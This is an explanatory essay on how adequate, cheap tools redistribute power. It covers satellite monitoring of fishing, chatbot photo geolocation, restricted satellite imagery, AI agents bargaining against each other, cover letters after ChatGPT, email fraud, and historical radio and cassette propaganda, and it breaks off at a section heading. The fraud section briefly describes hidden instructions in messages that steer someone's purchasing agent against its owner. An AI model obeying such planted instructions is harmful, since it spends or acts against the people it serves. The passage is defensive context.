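An untracked boat isn't necessarily breaking the law. Some boats aren't required to broadcast, and others may broadcast where satellites receive the signals poorly, as in parts of Asia. AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia fish about equally, but the radar images show 70% of fishing vessels in Asia.

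Better AI would probably add little to the detection step. The images resolve about 20 metres, so the team found more than 95% of ships over 50 metres long but missed most of those under 15 metres. A stronger model can't detect a wooden boat that left no trace in the image, but a higher-resolution satellite could. The fishing classifier has more room to improve, because one mistake in ten is a lot when its output is used to accuse someone.

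### Two studies of protected waters

Two studies published in *Science* on the same day in July 2025 used satellite data to look for fishing in marine protected areas, and they seem to disagree at first. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach et al., 2025) found industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. Two thirds of the detected vessels were untracked, rising to 80% in the most strictly managed areas. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino et al., 2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Slovenia, each time a satellite passed over. The density in unprotected national waters was nine times as high.

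The studies covered different places. Many protected areas allow industrial fishing, but Raynor and colleagues looked only at those that ban it. The 80% is also a share of the vessels present, so it can be high even where there are very few.

It is less clear that the bans caused the low numbers. According to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* (2025), Seguin's team found that a protected area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its type of protection, and urged governments to put protected areas where boats want to fish. If governments mostly protect waters that few boats visit, a ban will look more effective than it is. Pristine Seas, which promotes marine reserves, funded the study by Raynor and colleagues.

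### From a radar spot to a fine

Duke University (2024) quotes Kroodsma as saying that this kind of monitoring used to be available only to those who could pay and is now free to all nations. Small island states should benefit most, since they control huge areas of sea with very few patrol boats. The share of fishing done by boats that do not broadcast their positions also varies between these states. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates that in late 2019 such boats made up 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

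Kiribati, which has about 120,000 people, has shown that a small state can use tracking data against illegal fishing. In 2015 it caught a tuna boat, the Marshalls 203, that had been fishing in its newly closed Phoenix Islands reserve. Tracks from an early version of Global Fishing Watch supported the case, and the owner paid a fine of a million dollars and donated another million. The boat had been broadcasting its position, however, so Kiribati knew its name and owner, and it had a patrol vessel to make the arrest.

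An untracked boat is much harder to pursue. Radar images show a boat as a spot but don't identify it, and the two satellites together passed over the same coastal waters only about every six days, until one failed in December 2021. A boat travelling at 10 knots covers about 440 kilometres a day, so a patrol that sets out the next morning probably won't find it. The images are more useful for deciding where to patrol next month, or for showing that a foreign fleet keeps coming back.

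### Asking a chatbot where a photograph was taken

Bellingcat, an investigative group that works mostly from public images, often has to establish where a photograph or video was taken. Investigators start with broad clues and then narrow down the location. The GeoGuessr champion Casapu, who helped test AI models at Georgia Tech (2026), starts with the country and then uses vegetation, landscape and architecture.

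In June 2025, Bellingcat tested whether 20 AI models could identify where 25 of its staff's holiday photos, taken on every continent, were shot. It used Google Lens, an image search tool, for comparison. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) notes that only a few ChatGPT models beat Lens, and not by much. Bellingcat repeated the test two months later, scoring each answer from 0 for no attempt to 10 for the exact place. It dropped five photos that it had published in the meantime, since a model might have found them online.

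| Test | Tools and photos | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Two chatbots, Bing and Bard | Neither was reliable |
| June 2025 | 20 models, 25 photos | ChatGPT's o4-mini-high was best |
| August 2025 | 24 models, 20 photos | Google's AI Mode was best |

Newer models were not consistently better at geolocating photos. OpenAI's GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high, and the version that cost 200 euros a month did no better on the five hardest photos. Grok 4 scored only slightly higher than Grok 3. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which reprints Bellingcat's article, warns that this ability may plateau or even get worse.

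The evidence for a plateau is thin. The tests were two months apart, and with only 20 photos, a model that goes from 0 to 10 on two of them raises its average by a full point. AI Mode was the first tool to recognise the Dutch beach at Noordwijk, which suggests there was still room to improve. Older models had mostly chosen Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. AI Mode ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 but beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, so the tools around the model may matter as much as the model.

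How good does such a model have to be? Suppose finding a place by hand takes $s$ hours, checking a suggested place against maps and satellite images takes $c$ hours, and the model is right with probability $q$. An investigator who asks the model first needs on average

$$T = c + (1 - q)\,s$$

hours. This is less than $s$ whenever $q$ is greater than $c/s$. If a search takes ten hours and a check takes half an hour, a model that is right more than 5% of the time already saves work. One that is right half the time cuts the average to 5.5 hours, and one that is right 80% of the time cuts it to 2.5. The capability threshold is therefore very low, but better models keep saving time.

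This assumes that the check catches every wrong answer. Someone in a hurry could accept Scheveningen because it has a beach, a hotel and a Ferris wheel, and overlook that its wheel stands on a pier while the one in the photo stands behind dunes. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, compared the new models to an electric whisk (quoted in Willison, 2025). They do the same job faster, but the investigator still has to check the result.

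### Companies that can withhold the pictures

Investigators need recent, sharp images to check a location, and a few companies supply most of them. The US government has twice shown that it can interrupt the supply.

In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's accounts in a programme that shares commercial satellite images the government has bought. AFP's *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv* (2025) quotes the responsible agency as calling the suspension temporary. Maxar, one of the suppliers, said nothing had changed for its other customers. Users received notices citing "an administrative request", according to Euromaidan Press' *Maxar confirms US government blocked Ukrainian access to satellite data* (2025). Washington had also stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and on 11 March it agreed to resume. Ukraine's excellent analysts and extensive local knowledge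 could not replace the images.

The second interruption affected the public. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the American company Planet Labs delayed new images of the region by four days and then by two weeks. It said this was its own decision (The Spokesman-Review, *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*). On 4 April it announced that it would withhold the images indefinitely because the US government had asked all suppliers to do so (Shakil, 2026, Reuters). Vantor, formerly Maxar, had also limited access. US law allows the government to restrict licensed satellite companies for national security reasons, and both firms depend heavily on government contracts, so its requests are hard to refuse.

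*Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026) suggests that Planet restored some access in the summer. But in November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the restrictions had spread to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. Officials feared that Iran would use the images to target American forces. That fear is reasonable in general, but Columbia Journalism Review noted that there was no evidence that Iran had used any American company's images. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply the same pictures, NEWSru.co.il reported in December. The restrictions may therefore hurt newspapers more than armies that have China's support.

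According to the aviation company MiGFlug, Bellingcat responded with a free map of probable damage in Iran and the Gulf, based on Sentinel-1 radar. EAMENA's *Iran's Endangered Urban Heritage* describes how researchers use the same satellite to monitor historic buildings in four Iranian cities. The radar can show that a city block has changed, but at a resolution of about 20 metres, a school 60 metres long spans only about three pixels. Investigators can't tell from those pixels what kind of building it was or which weapon hit it. An AI model could produce a sharper image, but only by inventing the detail.

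Even Global Fishing Watch, which publishes its results for free, relies on European radar, AIS signals from two commercial companies and Google's computers. Charities paid for the 2024 study. A small state that builds its patrols around the service saves a lot of money but has little say if one of these suppliers withdraws.

### Fabricated images

People whom investigators might expose can also publish false evidence. States did this before image generators existed. In July 2014, days after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine, Russia's defence ministry published satellite images that supposedly showed Ukrainian missile launchers on the move. Bellingcat concluded in 2015 that the ministry had altered the images and given them false dates. Other specialists doubted one of its tests for altered pixels, but Bellingcat also made a simpler comparison, which showed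 that commercial images of the same fields, taken on known dates, did not match the ministry's.

Generators make such fakes much easier to produce, but checking them still takes time. If each check takes half an hour and a team receives one fake for every genuine video, it spends an hour on checks per genuine video. With nine fakes for each genuine one, it spends five hours. A small group might give up on the subject, which would suit the forger as well as having the fakes believed.

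Investigators who rely on software that looks for traces of AI generation have to keep up with forgers, who can switch to a newer generator. Comparing a picture with an independent record of the same place is safer because it works however good the forger's model is. But investigators need access to such a record, so a government that blocks recent satellite images of an area also makes forgeries of that area harder to disprove.

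Fakes also help people deny real evidence. In July 2018, a video of soldiers in Cameroon shooting two women and two small children spread online, and the government called it fake.

### When exposure has consequences

Amnesty International and volunteers online compared the weapons and uniforms in the video with those of Cameroon's army. In August 2018 the government dropped its denial and arrested seven soldiers. The BBC's own investigation, published in September, matched the mountain ridge in the background to satellite images after a Cameroonian source suggested where to look, and used the soldiers' shadows to estimate the date. In 2020 a military court sentenced four of the soldiers to ten years in prison. We can't tell how much each investigation contributed, but Cameroon received military aid from the United States, which probably made the denial harder to keep up.

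Investigators were at least as thorough in examining the missile that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Teams at the New York Times, the BBC, Bellingcat and elsewhere used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had struck the school. They used videos to identify it as a Tomahawk, an American missile. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that President Trump denied American involvement. Defense Secretary Hegseth said that "open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had also found the United States responsible.

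The investigators were apparently right and had some of the largest audiences in the world, but the war went on. Five weeks after the strike, the government asked satellite companies to withhold their images. No outside power could punish the United States for its denial the way the United States might have punished Cameroon.

Fishing companies are easier to pressure because they need licences and ports that will take their catch. The Nature Conservancy's *Strictly Protected Marine Areas Can Effectively Deter Most Industrial Fishing* argues that a higher chance of detection makes illegal fishing less attractive. Detection deters fishing only if it leads to punishment. Suppose the fine is a million dollars and satellites raise the chance of detection from 10% to 90%. If a coast guard catches one in a hundred of the boats it detects, the expected fine rises from 1,000 dollars to 9,000, which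 a captain might treat as a business expense. If it catches one in five, the expected fine with satellites is 180,000 dollars.

Paolo and colleagues found the densest fishing in the world off the west coast of the Korean Peninsula, where untracked boats gathered each May while China banned fishing in its own waters. This fishing fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic, years before the team published its map.

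## Bargaining, job applications and fraud, where the other side uses AI too

An investigator can expose a forged picture without a better AI model than the forger's by comparing the picture with an independent record of the same place. Someone haggling over a price has no such record. If both sides leave the haggling to AI, the result depends on how the two models compare, and someone whose model was good enough last year may lose money this year because the other side has bought a better one.

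### Only the difference counts

Chess ratings show why a contested task has no fixed capability threshold. The physicist Arpad Elo designed a system in which every player has a rating and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player's rating is $D$ points higher, that player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0.

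| Lead in rating points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

If there are no draws, these are win rates. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so a player rated 1,400 should do as well against one rated 1,200 as a player rated 2,800 does against one rated 2,600. A player who gains 400 points in a year has improved a great deal, but their results won't change if every opponent has gained as much.

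Small leads also add up. A player with a 100-point lead still loses about a third of the games, but over 100 games without draws that player will win the majority more than 99% of the time. Similarly, a company that negotiates thousands of contracts a year can count on gaining from a slight advantage in haggling, though a person who sells one car may never notice a slight disadvantage.

Bargaining is only partly a contest, though. Suppose a seller would accept 20 dollars for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to 50. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and together they gain 30 dollars. An AI agent acting for either side has to close such a deal and avoid one that loses money, which a moderately good model may do as well as the best. It also has to get a good share of the 30 dollars, and no level of quality is enough for that.

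### An office market with Claude on both sides

In December 2025 Anthropic let its models trade for its own staff for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in the San Francisco office each got 100 dollars to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. A Claude agent for each employee then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the office's chat system without checking back with the employee. Afterwards people handed over the actual goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

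The market ran four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs was real, and nobody knew which until they had filled in a survey. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

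Because people were assigned models at random, Anthropic could compare the same people and the same items under both. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were really equal.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
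| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about 20 dollars, so the better model moved prices by roughly an eighth in its owner's favour. Each person took part in about 5.4 deals in the real run, so the better agent was worth roughly 14 dollars to someone with a 100-dollar budget, counting only its effect on prices.

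Some individual differences were much larger. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Opus also asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

The people who lost money don't seem to have noticed. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, this split could easily be chance, but it would also fit three in five people really preferring Opus. So the evidence that people didn't notice is weaker than the evidence that they got worse prices. But the survey showed participants the results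 of all four runs side by side, while a customer in a real market would see only one, with nothing to compare it to.

Some employees told their agents to haggle hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions. Users of the weaker model apparently couldn't make up for its disadvantage just by telling it to be tough.

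The experiment was a small pilot in which volunteers from a single AI company traded minor possessions with colleagues. Anthropic also sells both models, so it benefits if customers think they need the more expensive one. The price effects come only from completed deals and may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, as Anthropic points out. Both models were current in late 2025, so the results don't show how a cheap model from a year later would do against Opus 4.5.

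### Size, style and the opponent

Better models usually got better prices in other experiments too. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers also used six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions got better prices as buyers and as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study.

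Sellers who used one of three weak models against a DeepSeek-R1 buyer received 9.5% less on average than R1 got when it sold to itself. Buyers with a weak model paid about 2% more. The average payment was about 1.4 million dollars, so these averages mostly reflect house sales. The percentages refer to the price rather than the profit, so a car dealer with a 10% margin would lose nearly all of it if the price fell by 9.5%.

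Besides haggling badly, the weak models overspent. Qwen2.5-7B broke its budget limit in about 12% of cases, and several models told the seller their budget early on and then paid more than the retail price. The newer and stronger models made such mistakes much less often. Avoiding them takes only a certain level of ability, and a user with a cheap model could largely prevent them by adding a simple program that blocks any payment above a set limit.

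Differences in haggling skill persist among much better models. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models against rule-based opponents. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, captured 3.7 times as much of the available gain as the worst, GPT-4o-mini, which did worse than a script that made fixed concessions. Even among models that closed nearly every possible deal, the share of the gain they captured ranged from 52% to 69%.

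Part of the gap may come from bargaining style. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost as a seller, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then made concessions, and did well on both price and the number of deals it closed. Gemini 2.5 Flash settled quickly and got less. A user can tell any model to open high, and the sellers in Anthropic's office who named high asking prices got more money, though they may have had better things to sell.

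In simulated supply contracts, models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against copies of themselves over how much a shop would order and what it would pay. As the buyer, Qwen2.5-14B, an older and much smaller model, took about 53% of the gain from each deal, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took only 38%. This doesn't show that the smaller model bargains better, because its opponent was also easier. As the seller, Qwen2.5-14B sold at a loss in about a tenth of its deals.

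In direct matches between OpenAI's models, the larger one did better, as expected. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the gain when it sold to GPT-5-mini, which kept 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. Among the companies' flagship models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 in both roles, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. But the cost of delay that the instructions set for each side affected the split more than the choice of model did. So a better model helps, but general rankings only roughly predict which model will bargain better against a particular opponent.

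The same contracts show the threshold again. The cheapest and oldest group of models lost money on 19% of their deals, the middle group on 0.6%, and the flagships on none.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such skills pay off over a longer period. The researchers, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, built the simulation on data from the company's shopping platforms. Each model started with 100,000 yuan and ran up to four online shops for a simulated year, finding suppliers, bargaining with them, setting prices and dealing with returns. GPT-5.6 Sol ended the year with about 1.43 million yuan on average. The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, ended with about 416,000. Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some of their runs.

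These gaps come from running the whole business, and bargaining was only part of that. The models differed less in bargaining, where they kept from about 60% to 81% of the bargaining range, and the best bargainer, Claude Opus 4.7, earned only a middling profit. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices over the year from honest suppliers they bought from repeatedly, so there was still a lot to gain.

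The suppliers in this simulation followed fixed rules and never improved, whereas real suppliers can buy better models too. A model bargaining with the simulated suppliers could eventually reach a practical ceiling by getting the lowest price their rules allow.

### What the race costs

Suppose two firms make a deal worth 100 dollars to them together. They split it evenly if their agents are equally good, but if one firm has a better agent, that firm gets 60 dollars. The better agent costs 3 dollars more per deal. These numbers are invented, but a gap of this size would not be surprising given the experiments.

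| | Firm A's gain | Firm B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the cheap agent | 50 | 50 |
| Only A upgrades | 57 | 40 |
| Both upgrade | 47 | 47 |

Each firm does better by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade and each ends up 3 dollars worse off than if neither had. The company that sells the better agent gets the 6 dollars, and it could charge each firm almost 10 before either would choose not to upgrade. In routine customer service, by contrast, competition among many adequate suppliers pushes the price of a chat toward its cost.

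This assumes that firms know they are losing. If they are like the people in Anthropic's office, firms with weak agents may go on accepting 40 dollars and think the deals are fair. Large companies can afford to test several agents on the same negotiation before choosing one, but most households won't do that.

People can also avoid haggling. A buyer with a cheap agent can ask ten sellers for a price, which makes them compete with each other. Shops with fixed prices don't haggle, and customers might prefer them if they came to distrust agents that bargain.

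### Cover letters after ChatGPT

On one large website for freelance work, having the best writing model does not seem to determine which applicant wins the job, even though applicants compete with one another.

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Proposals that address the details of the job take some time to write, which used to make them useful evidence about the worker. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that such a signal works if it is easier for able people to send than for others, because then mostly able people will bother to send it. Employers could reasonably assume that someone who read the posting carefully would also do the work carefully.

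In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much employers relied on this. They had data from January 2021 to July 2024 on 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of 30 to 250 dollars. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18 by answering nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the goal of the task. A proposal got no credit for tailoring if it was almost identical to another one by the same worker.

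They then calculated how much less a worker would have to charge to be as likely to be hired as someone with a better proposal. The table gives this for a difference of one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) and for a difference of one point. The last figure uses the ratio of their estimates for score and price.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
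| Average score of a proposal | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a standard deviation in the score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a standard deviation in reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Value of one point in the score | about $9.20 | about $3.30 |

Proposals got better on average, and employers gave them less weight. That weight fell more per point than per standard deviation because scores became more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points than before. Meanwhile, employers gave much more weight to a worker's reputation on the site, which depends mostly on past jobs.

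Galdin and Silbert also explain why the letters had stopped working. Before ChatGPT, proposals that workers spent longer on scored higher, and hired workers with higher scores were more likely to finish the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, those that took longer scored lower, perhaps because editing the tool's text made it match the posting less closely. After ChatGPT, a high score also no longer predicted whether the hired worker would do the job well. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

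To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals reveal nothing about workers. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to need higher pay, so they lose out when employers choose mainly by price. Wages fell by 5%, but employers were hardly affected, because they got worse workers but paid less. The real market had not gone that far by 2024, since employers still valued better proposals somewhat. The simulation also covers only small coding jobs between strangers, and employers who can interview people have other ways to judge them.

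Reputation is a poor replacement for cover letters. By the paper's estimate, the visible facts about workers, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Reputation also doesn't help newcomers. After ChatGPT's release, 84% of the workers who applied had never won a job on the site, up from 71% before, and the good programmers among them had lost their easiest way to stand out.

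An applicant gains little by paying for the best model, because an adequate one can write a tailored letter and employers discount the letter anyway. Bargaining still matters when both sides use AI because they are negotiating the price itself, whereas a letter mattered only as evidence about the applicant. When AI makes such evidence easy to produce, the people who relied on it look for evidence that is still hard to fake.

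### Fraudulent email

Email fraud has some of both, because a fraudulent message must get past the filter and then convince the reader. Clumsy writing used to be a useful warning sign, but an adequate model removes it in whatever language the reader speaks. As with the tailored proposals, people lost a signal they had relied on, and using the very best model probably helps a fraudster little more in convincing the reader.

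As long as a fraud filter judges messages by their text, it competes with the fraudsters who write them. Suppose a mail provider receives a million fraudulent messages and stops 99.9% of them, so that 1,000 get through. If fraudsters adapt and the filter now stops 99.5%, 5,000 get through. Customers see five times as much fraud, although the share stopped has fallen by only 0.4 percentage points. The provider could make the filter stricter, but it would then block more genuine messages.

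However, providers also have information that doesn't depend on how well a message is written. They can check whether the message really comes from the address it claims, whether the sender has written to the recipient before, and whether many other customers have reported the same sender. A large provider sees far more of this information than a small one, so it may keep an advantage even if both use the same model. These checks help much less when a criminal has taken over a real person's account.

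It is hard to tell which side is gaining. Providers can count the fraud they stop but not the fraud they miss, and many victims never report it. A fall in blocked messages could mean that fraudsters have given up or that they have got better at avoiding detection.

*E-Commerce Bench* offers a little indirect evidence about how well AI models defend against fraud. Roughly a quarter of the suppliers to its simulated shops were fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money but ranked 16th of 18 models at avoiding these suppliers, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at avoiding them. A company that chose its purchasing agent by profit alone would have picked one of the models most easily cheated. But Fan and colleagues kept the fraudulent suppliers' behaviour the same in every run, so the test can't show how the models would do against a fraudster who learns from failed attempts.

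AI agents that read messages for their owners also give fraudsters a new target. Anthropic warns that in a less friendly market than its own office, people could hide instructions in their messages to make another person's agent do something its owner didn't want. An agent that buys things or pays invoices would need to resist such tricks, and fraudsters would keep looking for new ones. A better model may well be worth paying for here, although a spending limit or a human signature on large payments would also protect the owner of a worse one.

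Companies can rely less on the text of a message. Staff who receive an email with new bank details for a supplier can call the supplier on a number they already have. The call takes a few minutes per change and works however well the email is written. But it requires an existing relationship, so new suppliers, like new freelancers, will find it harder to be believed.

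## Radio, cassettes and the Kalashnikov rifle

Long before AI, cheap but adequate tools changed who could influence other people. Radios, cassette recorders and Kalashnikov rifles were easy to use and spread to millions of people who could never have afforded anything better. Historians and economists have had decades to study who gained power as a result.

### German radio before and after January 1933

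A radio listener needs only a set that makes speech understandable, and by the 1930s factories were making these fairly cheaply, but a broadcaster needs a transmitter, a frequency and usually the government's permission. In early 1933 German listeners kept the same sets while control of the stations changed almost overnight, so researchers can compare the same technology under different control.

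Under the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919, the state supervised broadcasting and eventually used it for pro-government news. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with good and poor access to radio. They estimated the signal strength in each place and used local radio subscription records to work out how strong a signal had to be before more people listened.

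While radio news favoured the Weimar government, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with access to radio. The effect was far too small to stop the party, whose share of the national vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the stations broadcast in his favour in the five weeks before the last competitive election. Access to radio then helped the Nazis, whose vote rose to 43.9%, though violence against their opponents also contributed.

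The influence the Nazis gained by controlling radio stations varied from place to place. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, summarises findings by Adena's team that, during the dictatorship, radio propaganda led to more denunciations of Jews where anti-Semitism had long been strong but had the opposite effect where it had historically been weak.

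The regime also made receivers cheaper. In August 1933 it introduced a standard set, the *Volksempfänger* (people's receiver), for 76 Reichsmarks, and in 1938 a smaller one for 35. These sets had no short-wave band and picked up distant stations poorly, but they were good enough for a government that wanted people to hear its own stations. Listeners who wanted foreign news would have benefited greatly from a better set, at least until the regime made listening to foreign stations a crime in 1939.

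### Hate radio in the Rwandan hills

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. About a third of households owned a radio in 1991.

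The stronger of RTLM's two transmitters put out only 1,000 watts, less than an electric kettle uses, but few Rwandans could have got permission to broadcast. One of RTLM's founders had run the agency that regulated the media, and the station borrowed staff and equipment from the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much violence the station caused. Comparing regions with and without RTLM would have been misleading, because its founders may have placed the transmitters where they expected support. But within a small area, whether a hill happens to block the signal is close to chance. He used maps and the transmitters' specifications to predict reception for every square of 90 by 90 metres, and then calculated the share of each village that could hear RTLM. To measure violence, he counted the people whom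 local courts later prosecuted. His main equation is

$$\log h_i = \beta r_i + \pi X_i + \gamma_c + \varepsilon_i$$

where $h_i$ is the number of people prosecuted in village $i$ and $r_i$ the share of the village with reception. $X_i$ stands for features such as altitude and distance from the transmitter, $\gamma_c$ accounts for differences between communes (the next larger districts), and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error.

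| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Prosecutions with full reception, compared with none | 62–69% more |
| Share of all participation that RTLM caused | about 10% (51,000 people) |
| Extra militia members from reception in their own village | about 6,000 |
| Extra militia members from reception in nearby villages | about 16,000 |

The national effect was much smaller than the effect of full reception because on average only about a fifth of a village could hear the station. Reception of Radio Rwanda, which broadcast far less extreme material, had no significant effect, so access to radio alone does not seem to explain the result. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that plausible errors in the reception map would account for only about a thirteenth of the effect he found from nearby villages.

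Danning objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. Rural people in Zambia and Kenya carried radios to work and listened in groups, and Rwandans probably did the same. Someone whose home was in a valley without reception could have heard RTLM in a hillside field. Danning therefore tested whether reception helps predict which of two randomly chosen villages had more prosecutions. Yanagizawa-Drott's model picked the right village 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% without it.

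That test could easily miss a modest effect, because villages differed for many reasons and reception could have mattered while barely improving the ranking. And if people without reception at home heard RTLM elsewhere, comparing villages would probably understate the station's effect. Danning also points out that more households owned radios than could receive RTLM, but those radios could pick up Radio Rwanda, which had eight transmitters. His employer, a free-speech organisation, had some interest in concluding that hate radio did little. Even so, without data on who listened, the 10% figure is very uncertain.

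For *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus surveyed 210 people who had confessed to and been convicted of taking part in the Rwandan genocide, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that officials, local leaders or groups of violent men had recruited them in person. They may have lied, but blaming the radio would have been an easy excuse. The most extreme recorded broadcasts also date mostly from mid-May onwards, when most of the killing was over.

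These findings are closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's than they first appear. In Straus's survey, 15% of respondents said that radio led them to take part, and most of the extra militia members in Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate came from nearby villages, as one would expect if listeners recruited others. The two disagree more sharply about the equipment. A technician cited by Straus testified that the mountain transmitter was weaker than the one in the capital, but in Yanagizawa-Drott's data it is ten times as powerful. If the technician was right, the reception map is badly wrong.

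Straus thinks RTLM had a marginal but real effect, mainly by coordinating local leaders and showing who held power, and he kept to this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019). So the station strengthened people who already controlled soldiers and militias, and it gave ordinary radio owners no comparable way to answer them.

### Khomeini's sermons on cassette

The electronics company Philips introduced the compact cassette in 1963 and let other manufacturers use the design. Unlike a radio set, a cassette recorder could make copies. By the 1970s many Iranian households owned one.

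In 1964 the Shah of Iran exiled Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric who opposed him. Khomeini lived mostly in Najaf, a centre of Shia learning in Iraq, and pilgrims and students smuggled tapes of his sermons home. After he moved to a village near Paris in October 1978, his aides could phone a message to supporters in Tehran, who recorded and copied it. The Shah controlled radio and television, but he could not stop people from copying tapes in their homes.

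Suppose someone makes 20 copies of an hour-long sermon and gives them to 20 people, who each make another 20, and so on. The third round produces 8,000 tapes, and nobody has spent more than 20 hours copying. These tapes are copies of copies of copies, but the extra hiss would spoil music more than speech, which is still clear, so an expensive recorder would have made little difference.

The tapes still needed people to pass them on and play them. Annabelle Sreberny-Mohammadi and Ali Mohammadi, media scholars who were in Iran at the time, argue in *Small Media, Big Revolution* (1994) that tapes and photocopied leaflets worked because they travelled through religious networks that people trusted. Preachers and bazaar merchants could distribute them, and people often listened together. Unlike leaflets, the tapes carried Khomeini's own voice, which mattered because only about half of the population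 could read. They also let him comment on events within days from exile.

In *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), the sociologist Charles Kurzman argues that many senior clerics were reluctant to confront the Shah, and that Khomeini's followers had to win over mosques while the protests were already under way. Tapes may have helped them, since worshippers who had heard Khomeini could press a hesitant preacher to speak out.

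Nobody has measured the effect of the tapes the way Yanagizawa-Drott measured RTLM's. Iranians also heard news of the protests from the BBC's Persian radio service, and strikes in the oil fields and the army's declaration of neutrality did much to bring down the monarchy. The tapes let the opposition speak to the country without controlling a station, but it is much harder to say whether the Shah would have survived without them.

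Khomeini, who had a following that other critics of the Shah lacked, gained the most power. After the monarchy fell in February 1979, his supporters took over radio and television and kept them under state control. Iranians went on copying cassettes, which now included banned pop songs by Iranian singers in Los Angeles.

### A rifle good enough for short distances

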